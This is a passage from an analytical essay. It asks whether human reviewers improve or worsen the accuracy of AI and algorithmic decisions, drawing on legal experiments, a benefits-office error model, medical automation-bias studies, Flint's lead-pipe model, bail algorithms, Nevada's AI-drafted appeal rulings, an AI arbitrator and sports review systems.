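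Posner and Saran later gave this problem to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time. The judges had done so about half the time, roughly the rate expected from choosing between two states' laws at random. Posner presented both studies in an April 2026 lecture and said that some of the judges had made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

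GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that a language model can apply a technical legal doctrine more reliably than experienced judges. The evidence covers one doctrine and one set of invented facts. The researchers supplied those facts, whereas a trial judge often has to work out first who is telling the truth. Klerman and Spamann had also published their experiment before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model could have learned from their discussion of the correct answers.

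### What counts as an error

Posner and Saran followed Klerman and Spamann in defining an error as a departure from the law. They warn that such a departure may not be lawless, because when the law is an open standard, a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using the discretion the standard gives her.

That could excuse some of the judges' errors, but probably not most. Klerman and Spamann report in a summary for a law blog, Lutzi's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023), that the judges were less predictable than expected even under a seemingly clear rule. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many who should have applied the newer standard tended to decide as the older rule required. The judges also showed some bias towards plaintiffs but none towards the more sympathetic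 party, so the two experiments with judges gave conflicting results on whether sympathy matters.

Posner and Saran accept that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but they ask whether that made it a better or worse judge. They reason that if law students apply the law as strictly as the model does, and nobody thinks students are ready to be judges, strictness can't be what makes a judge good. Judges may have learned from experience when following a precedent would be unjust. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Anthropic's Claude wrote as a summary of the study and Posner and Saran lightly edited, calls such departures from precedent "essential features" of judging. The summary also suggests that AI could be valuable where emotion might cloud a judge's decision, but Posner and Saran added that they doubt there are many such cases.

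The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. Students lack many things that judges have, such as practice at running a trial, so their strictness may not be what disqualifies them. The war crimes judges also did not mention the defendant's character in their reasons. If sympathy improved their decisions, they should have been able to explain how, and nobody can appeal against a reason that a judge has not given.

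The case for departing from the rule is stronger when the rule itself is in doubt, as it is for the fruit picker whose earnings vary from month to month. A consistent machine can't settle that doubt. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five AI models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Both models were highly consistent, but lawyers who disagree about whether to break such a contract would also disagree about which model was accurate.

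A correct result also doesn't show how a model reached it. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that people have mistaken persuasive legal writing for evidence of principled legal reasoning, when experiments with language models show that the writing can exist without the reasoning. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones behind its decision. He still wants people to decide the closest cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A coin flip is no more accurate when a judge does it, so his view is about who should decide.

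### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose that a machine gets a share *a* of its cases right, each case has only two possible outcomes, and a person reviews every output. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. Errors made up a share 1 − *a* of the cases, so she removes (1 − *a*)*d* of them. She also adds *af* new ones. Accuracy after review is therefore

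*a* + (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*,

and review improves accuracy only when

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*.

At the benefits office, *a* is 0.98, so the system makes 200 errors in 10,000 claims. If officials catch half of them, *d* is 0.5 and they correct 100. Their review then reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than 100 of the 9,800 correct decisions, which is about 1.02%. If they overturn 2%, they add 196 errors, and the office ends up with 296 errors instead of 200.

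As the machine becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that they might wrongly change. The limit on *f* therefore quickly becomes stricter, even for a reviewer who catches every mistake.

| Machine's accuracy | Limit on *f* if she corrects half the errors | Limit on *f* if she corrects every error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
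| 98% | 1.02% | 2.04% |
| 99% | 0.51% | 1.01% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.10% |

Dividing both sides of the condition by *f*(1 − *a*) gives *d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The ratio has to exceed 49 at 98% accuracy and 999 at 99.9%. In the earlier example, the officials who heard everyone's appeals were right 90% of the time whatever the system had decided, so they were nine times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. Since 90% of the refusals were correct, their review did not change the number of errors.

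An office can loosen the limit by choosing what people review. Suppose the system marks 500 claims as doubtful, and 100 of its 200 errors are among them. The system is 80% accurate on those claims, so officials who correct half the errors there can overturn up to 12.5% of the correct outputs without adding more errors than they remove. This works only if the marked claims are more likely to be wrong than the rest.

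The limit also assumes that every error is equally bad. If officials review only refusals, and the office considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment, correcting one refusal outweighs up to five wrongful payments. With 98% of refusals correct and half the errors caught, the limit on *f* rises to about 5.1%. Review could then be worth having even if it increased the number of errors.

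### How well people spot a machine's mistakes

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared what governments expect of reviewers with research on what people can do. Of the 41 policy documents he collected, 20 restrict decisions made by machine alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies assign to them.

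One cause is automation bias. A reviewer can miss a problem because the system gave no warning, which researchers call an omission error. For example, a caseworker might not open a claimant's payslips because the screen shows no alert. A reviewer can also follow a wrong output despite evidence against it, which researchers call a commission error. The caseworker might sign a refusal even though the payslip in front of her shows that the system counted the same wages twice. Experts make both kinds of error, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites early research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases, which puts *d* between 52% and 67%.

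Automation bias lowers *d*, but it can't by itself make an accurate system's results worse, because a caseworker who accepted every output would correct no errors and add none. Results get worse when people overturn correct outputs, which they also do. Green cites studies in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. Green also cites field data from American courts, where judges who overrode risk scores often left defendants worse off. In medicine, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who frequently dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

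In the studies Green reviewed, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use its predictions better, although several of the policies recommend giving them to reviewers. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and in one study they did so even when they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Showing people a model's inner workings also made them worse at noticing its errors.

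A more basic problem, according to Green, is that an agency usually buys a system because it outperforms the staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This is not true of every task, since a caseworker can easily confirm that a payslip belongs to the right claimant even if she is worse than the system at deciding whole claims. In one encouraging case Green reports, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An agency therefore needs to test its own reviewers rather than assume that they will succeed or fail.

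### Doctors with a failing machine

In a study of 357 patients at risk of heart disease, an AI-enabled stethoscope raised the share of valve disease cases detected from 46.2% to 92.3% (HealthDay, *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Detects More Valvular Heart Disease Cases*, 2026). This measure, called sensitivity, doesn't count false alarms, so a device that flagged every patient would score 100%. A doctor who could dismiss the false alarms and keep the correct detections would therefore be valuable.

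Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors can detect when a machine starts to fail. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using recommendations they believed came from an AI system with 96% accuracy. The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that, and none for the last ten. In those last ten, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording from the sound, which gave participants a further clue to the malfunction.

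With the 90% accurate system, the doctors classified 81.45% of the sounds correctly, so the system would have done better alone. When the system was right only 60% or 50% of the time, the doctors did better than it did but worse than doctors without its advice. When every recommendation was wrong, they got 58.33% right.

These results allow a rough estimate of *d* and *f*. In the last block every output was an error, so the doctors' accuracy there equals the share of errors they corrected, and *d* was about 58%. For the first block, the formula gives

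0.8145 = 0.9 + 0.1*d* − 0.9*f*.

Even if the doctors had missed every error in that block, *f* would have been 9.5%. If they caught 58% of the errors, as they did at the end, *f* was about 16%. The break-even limit for such doctors with a 90% accurate machine is 6.5%.

If the benefits office's officials had a *d* of 58% and an *f* of only 9.5%, they would correct 117 of the system's 200 errors and make 931 new ones. The office would end up with 1,014 errors, slightly more than its officials made before it bought the system. Real officials should do better, because comparing an income with a limit is easier than hearing a faint murmur, but their *f* would have to be about one-eighth as high for their review to reduce errors.

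Green had mentioned that making reviewers reach their own view before they see the machine's was a promising way to help them. Schlicker and colleagues had half the doctors do this. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block these doctors got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their unaided first answers had not got worse during the experiment, but many of them reached the right answer and then gave it up. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell, sooner than their trust in the machine did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that because the doctors believed the 96% figure, they doubted themselves rather than the machine.

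Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

The experiment has several limits. The doctors never met a patient, the machine's accuracy fell faster and further than it would with most real faults, and every doctor went through the four levels of accuracy in the same order. The mismatched pictures may explain part of the result in the last block, so the 58% figure may not reflect the share of errors the doctors caught earlier. These limits don't affect the comparison in the first block, where a mostly reliable machine did better than the doctors using it. But each doctor classified only ten sounds in that block, and the machine made only one error among them, so the doctors had little to correct.

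### What a final say costs

People often argue that a human should have the final say because a person would catch errors. If review lowers accuracy, that argument fails, and anyone who still wants a person to decide has to give another reason and accept the lower accuracy. In the benefits office, officials who catch half the errors and overturn 2% of the correct decisions cause 96 extra errors a year. In some of those cases, people who would have been paid are not.

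John Tasioulas never claimed that human judges make fewer mistakes, so his argument that a judge should stand behind her ruling can still hold despite this. But he would have to say how many more mistakes are worth accepting to have a judge who answers for her decision. Someone who defends giving humans the final say because it protects people from errors can't make this trade, because her goal was to prevent errors.

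Giving officials less than a full final say would reduce the drawback. If they may overturn an output only when they can point to a specific mistake, *f* should fall a long way, although they will also fail to correct errors that they sense but can't identify.

Review may add fewer errors than the office thinks, or even reduce them. The office counts an official as wrong whenever she departs from the annual standard. Suppose that 60 of the 196 decisions that officials "spoiled" were claims from people like the fruit picker, and that the monthly standard was the right one for them. Then the system made 260 errors, and the officials corrected 160 of them and made 136 new ones. Review would have reduced the errors from 260 to 236, whereas the office's records show an increase from 200 to 296. Review would reduce the total number of errors if there were more than 48 such claims.

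Posner and Saran faced the same difficulty when they counted judges' departures from the law as errors. It doesn't arise for the heart sounds, because the recordings came with diagnoses that the researchers could treat as correct. Where people disagree about the standard, an office has to examine the decisions its reviewers overturned before it concludes that the reviewers did harm.

### Approving the system instead of each decision

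Green thinks that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless, because it makes a bad system look safe and lets managers blame the staff who operate it. He argues that if a court would not allow a risk score without a judge to check it, there is little evidence to support allowing it when a judge does. He proposes scrutinizing the agency's decision to use the system rather than the system's individual outputs.

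An agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be forbidden regardless of accuracy, and Green mentions police facial recognition as a candidate. For other uses, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on open testing and how serious its errors would be.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
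|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

Where people would work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination with members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would keep monitoring the professionals' overrides once the system was in use. In effect, he wants agencies to measure *d* and *f* before they rely on reviewers.

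The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is a 2018 Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. This stage concerns authority as well as accuracy, since the council could reject a system that worked perfectly. It also makes the agency's leaders answer for the choice.

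In the benefits office, the proposal would probably let the system decide claims under the fixed income limit. Green warns that too much human involvement in such cases could lower the quality of decisions. The fruit picker's claim needs more discretion, so an official would decide it by default.

Meeting Green's burden of proof delays the use of a system that may be more accurate. Officials make 1,000 errors a year, and the system would make 200 if the firm's 98% figure is true. A six-month delay while the office gathers evidence and the council deliberates would then mean about 400 avoidable errors. Checking the firm's figure may justify that delay, but an agency should count those errors, particularly since nobody has asked the existing officials to pass the same test.

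Once a system is in use, auditors can check it without deciding every case. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, recommends this for medicine, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples after it reaches the market. He thinks systems that depend less on overworked clinicians could bring care to more people.

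Audits are well suited to catching the kind of failure that the doctors missed. Schlicker and colleagues note that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction, because they can follow a system's results across many patients. Suppose an auditor compares 100 outputs with confirmed diagnoses. A system that is 90% accurate will make about 10 mistakes, and one that has slipped to 60% will make about 40, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The auditor can then have the hospital switch off the system without having overturned any correct results. This doesn't help a patient whose wrong result was outside the sample until the hospital reviews earlier cases, so she still needs a way to ask for a second look.

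## Machines in use: where people kept the final say and where they lost it

Auditors can rarely check a machine's answers as directly as they could in Flint, Michigan, where crews could dig to see which homes had lead pipes. Flint's water crisis began in April 2014, when a state-appointed emergency manager in charge of the city's finances switched its water supply to the Flint River. The city failed to treat the river water properly, so the water corroded the service lines that connect homes to the water main, and lead got into the drinking water.

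The city's records of its service lines were incomplete and often wrong, so Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (*ActiveRemediation*, 2018) built a model to estimate the chance of a hazardous pipe at each address. It used facts such as the home's age, value and location, and it learned from every new dig. It was right for 91.6% of the 1,606 homes held back for testing.

In 2018 AECOM, a large engineering firm, took over the programme and stopped using the model. The hit rate, the share of digs that found a hazardous pipe, fell sharply. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) gives the figures up to the end of 2018. The last figure comes from *MLive*, in which BlueConduit, the model builders' company, summarises a local news report.

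| Period | How the city chose homes | Homes dug | Hazardous pipes found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2017 | Largely by the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| 2018, to mid-December | Every house on selected blocks, in all wards | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| After the model's return | By the model | | | 70% |

The fall exaggerates the model's contribution. The 2017 team worked where lead was most common, and Abernethy and colleagues say that their model influenced where crews dug small test holes more than which homes got new pipes. But Water Online (2019) cites an analysis, submitted to a court, which found that choosing homes at random would have worked better than the 2018 method.

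The final totals support this. According to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026), crews had dug at about 31,930 addresses by the time the city finished, and had replaced or capped 12,980 lead lines. Subtracting the work done through 2017 leaves about 23,100 addresses, about 6,750 of which had hazardous lines. Digging at random among those addresses would have found hazardous lines roughly 29% of the time, twice AECOM's rate. Subtracting the 2018 work as well leaves about 5,200 hazardous lines, which is within the range of 4,964 to 6,119 that Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, had given the court.

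### Who should choose where to dig

Residents had complained to the mayor, Karen Weaver, that crews dug up a neighbour's pipe and left theirs alone. She told AECOM to work in every ward and to check every house on the blocks it chose. AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, said the city did not want to explain to council members why their districts had no work, and that residents would not trust a computer model. The handover also went badly. AECOM signed its contract after the previous team had left, and Schwartz sent Wong five emails that nobody answered. Political pressure explains why the city spread the digging across its wards, but not fully why AECOM ignored the model when choosing blocks within them.

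The residents' reasons were reasonable. If the model gives a home a 5% chance of having a lead pipe, one in twenty such homes has one, and a family can find out whether theirs does only if someone digs. An unelected manager's decision had also just harmed them, and the city was asking them to trust predictions they couldn't see. According to NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, residents first got access to the predictions when a public map came out later.

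But most of the people who found out in 2018 what their pipes were made of had copper, while people with lead pipes waited. Between January and August, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, they dug at 163 homes and found it at 156. For every 100 digs the city moved from the Fifth Ward to the Second, it found about 90 fewer hazardous pipes.

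Local people also disagreed with one another. Concerned Pastors for Social Action, a Flint community group, was already suing the city and wanted the lead removed as fast as possible. A 2019 change to the legal settlement, described in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, required the city to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked as most likely to have hazardous lines. The programme still ran years late, so dropping the model explains only part of the delay. NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* lists missed deadlines, a finding of contempt against the city in March 2024 and the state's takeover of the remaining work.

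Huq mentioned Flint as a city that gave up an effective tool, and he was right that the model was effective at locating lead. But it could not determine whether every household deserved a dig, or how much delay was acceptable to treat the wards alike. Those were questions for an elected government, and the city eventually dug nearly everywhere, including at 18,950 addresses with copper pipes. It could have promised everyone a dig, reserved some for each ward and used the model to order the rest. The case supports the city's authority over the policy, but it also shows that residents were worse off when officials used that authority to overrule the model on a matter of fact. The officials also did not justify their choice well. A lawyer for the plaintiffs complained that the city could not explain how it was choosing areas, whereas the model's builders could identify which features of a house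 raised its score.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Flint abandoned its model all at once, so the case is little evidence of how well people choose when to overrule a machine. American bail judges make that choice repeatedly. They decide whether to release defendants before trial, and in many places an algorithm first estimates the risk and recommends a decision.

Their success is hard to measure because, as Solove and Matsumi pointed out, nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way around this that relies on similar defendants coming before judges who differ in how many they release. They used decisions that judges in one American city made from October 2016 onwards.

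In an invented example, a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of them miss court or get arrested again. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 130 of them do so. If the lenient judge released the same kinds of people as the strict one plus 200 more, those 200 account for the other 60 failures. That suggests a risk of about 30% among similar people whom the strict judge jailed, whose behaviour on release nobody could observe. Researchers can use a more elaborate version of this reasoning to estimate how a judge's overrides compare with what the algorithm would have achieved.

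Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than chance. A judge who overrides at random is as likely to reject any given correct recommendation as any given wrong one, so by the break-even formula the overrides help only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that they did so because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. A judge might learn at the hearing, for example, that a defendant with a poor record now has a sister who will drive him to court. A judge would be overreacting if he jailed a man because another defendant's crime was on the news last week, since that crime is not evidence about this man.

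A court could let only its best judges override the algorithm, but it would need many cases to identify them, and defendants would then face judges with different powers. It might do better to let every judge override the algorithm but require them to name the fact it missed. A judge could still give a bad reason, but someone could check it later.

The study measures only one kind of error. A judge may release a risky defendant because months in jail seem too harsh for someone charged with a minor offense but not convicted. If the defendant then misses court, the override counts against the judge, even if she weighed his freedom correctly. This is a reason to preserve some discretion, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did for sentencing in *Loomis*, but not a reason to think that most judges' overrides make better predictions.

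### Nevada's drafted rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The state has bought a Google system to write these rulings. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software transcribes the referee's Zoom hearing, the AI compares the transcript with past cases and the law and recommends a decision, and the referee then checks the findings and the law cited.

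The referee still listens to the claimant, and nothing becomes a ruling without a signature, but the referee checks a written decision instead of composing one. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool can draft a ruling in five minutes and that checking it can add 10 to 30 more. Without AI, the process takes from 10 minutes to several hours. An easy appeal might therefore take longer than before, and most of the time saved would come from hard appeals, where a quick check is most likely to miss something.

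Nevada's employment department (DETR) had earlier reported in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75%. But according to the Independent's later article, the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to introduce it within weeks. Testing had taken longer than officials expected, partly because the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The department says it has fixed both faults.

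Google's contract requires a 90% success rate, as judged by state workers. A system that only just met that standard would still leave referees 100 wrong drafts to catch in every 1,000. A referee who changed none of the 1,000 would be approving all 100 errors. A referee who changed 100 drafts might have corrected the wrong ones or spoiled good ones, so a review of referees' work would have to check which drafts they changed as well as how many.

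The referee's care matters more because the next reviewer has less power. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If a claimant loses because the referee skimmed the draft, the court may defer to a decision that nobody carefully considered.

The tool can be used without claimants' consent, and an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent complains that they can't opt out and may not know about it. State senator Skip Daly worries about the referees, saying, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." That risk would grow as the drafts improved, because a referee who has signed 200 good drafts has less reason to open the file before signing the next one.

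### An arbitrator who signs

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organisation that helps companies settle disputes out of court, offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this excludes any dispute that depends on whether a witness is believable.

Another law firm, Gowling WLG, explains the procedure. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The parties upload their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises each claim. It drafts an award only after the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate. The AAA chooses a human arbitrator to receive the draft, who, according to a leaflet from the association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025), "reviews, revises as needed, finalizes, and issues the award".

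In Nevada, a referee hears the parties and the machine does the writing. In this arbitration, the software also does the reading, and the parties can correct misunderstandings in an exchange with it. That exchange may serve them better than an ordinary arbitration would, since people who lose often suspect that the arbitrator never grasped their argument. But the human arbitrator gets a finished draft without having held a hearing to check it against. To stand behind the award, in Tasioulas's sense, she would have to go back to the documents, and the more of them she read, the less the parties would save in time and money, where the leaflet advertises savings of at least 35%.

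Neither the AAA nor Nevada appears to have published how many drafts its reviewers change. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell a careful reviewer of good drafts from one who signs everything.

Companies in a construction dispute have a real choice that Nevada's claimants lack. They can agree to use the AI arbitrator or pay for a human one, so their consent can largely justify its use. That consent is missing when parties choose a human arbitrator who then relies on AI. Parties who chose a person for her judgment have a complaint if they got a machine's, even if it was sound, but they may never find out. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a decision in Canada set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious blunders.

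### Balls, strikes and lines

Baseball reverses the order, with a person deciding first and a machine deciding any appeal. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, and a ball if it did not. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge these calls and have them checked by an automated system that tracks the pitch. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, and each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call.

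Over the season, players made 10,557 challenges and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players challenged about four pitches a game, usually ones they thought the umpire had missed, and let the great majority of calls stand, so the 54% is not the umpires' error rate across all calls.

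The 4,871 failed challenges did almost no damage, because a more accurate reviewer rarely overturns a correct call. In the benefits office, less accurate officials reviewed a more accurate machine, so every appeal by someone the system had rightly refused gave them another chance to make a mistake. Baseball also limits the number of challenges, which discourages weak ones. Huq feared that the wrong people would appeal, and batters are wrong slightly more often than they are right, but the limit keeps them from challenging every time. A benefits office could not fairly limit appeals this way, because a claimant who ran out might lose her rent money, while a batter loses only a pitch.

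The automated ball-strike system is accurate partly because the league wrote a rule that it could apply. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the strike zone is 17 inches wide and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the player's height, and the system checks the ball as it crosses the middle of the plate. The league had to choose these figures, as a parliament has to choose an income limit.

Professional tennis used to work in a similar way. From 2006, players at big tournaments could challenge a line judge's call, and a ball-tracking system decided whether it stood. Tournaments then began to let the system make every line call. The Australian Open and the US Open replaced their line judges in the early 2020s, and Wimbledon did so in 2025, though a chair umpire still runs each match. Players at these tournaments no longer have human line calls to challenge, so there is no current overturn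 rate to compare with baseball's 54%.

In Wimbledon's first year without line judges, someone switched off part of the ball-tracking system by mistake during a match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, and the system made no call on a ball that landed out. The umpire ordered the players to replay the point, which Pavlyuchenkova would have won if the ball had been called out. However accurate the system was when running, the tournament still needed a person who could notice that it had stopped and who was ready to make the call. Umpires get little practice at this when the machine makes every call.

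Sport is a useful test because little is at stake and the results are known immediately. A league can try a rule thousands of times in a season and count the results, which no court could do with prison sentences. Baseball shows that people can make the first decision while a machine makes the final one, and that relying on appeals loses little accuracy if the more accurate judge decides them. It also shows that a machine can affect decisions it never reviews. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, said that batters had become more selective and that pitchers had to throw into the zone more often.

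Sport can't show whether a defendant is owed a human judge. A called strike does not condemn anyone, and players agree to the rules when they take the job. Even if spectators are content with machine calls at Wimbledon, we can't infer that a prisoner would be content with a machine judge.

### Why an institution keeps a person

Baseball could have the machine call every pitch, as tennis does with every line call, but it lets the umpire's mistakes stand unless a player objects in time. That choice may reflect a belief that people should judge people, or it may equally reflect tradition, the umpires' interest in their jobs, or the entertainment of a challenge. The overturn rate can't be used to tell which, because it would be the same in each case.

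Liability is a possible motive in more serious settings. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges have less to fear from a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. If that is right, judges sometimes follow the algorithm to protect themselves, and an observer who saw only their high rate of agreement would mistake it for trust.

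Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges had the same legal power and the same algorithm throughout, so neither can explain why they used their discretion differently for a few weeks.

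Nevada's officials also give mixed reasons for keeping a referee. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, wants eligible people to get their benefits, and he mentions that rulings could end up in court. The state workers' union says that AI should never replace its members' judgment. If liability were the main reason, the state might stop requiring a referee's signature once a law protected it from lawsuits over automated rulings. The state's response to such a law would show which reason had moved its officials. But if claimants are owed a person's decision, the state would still owe them one under that law, even if it dismissed every referee.
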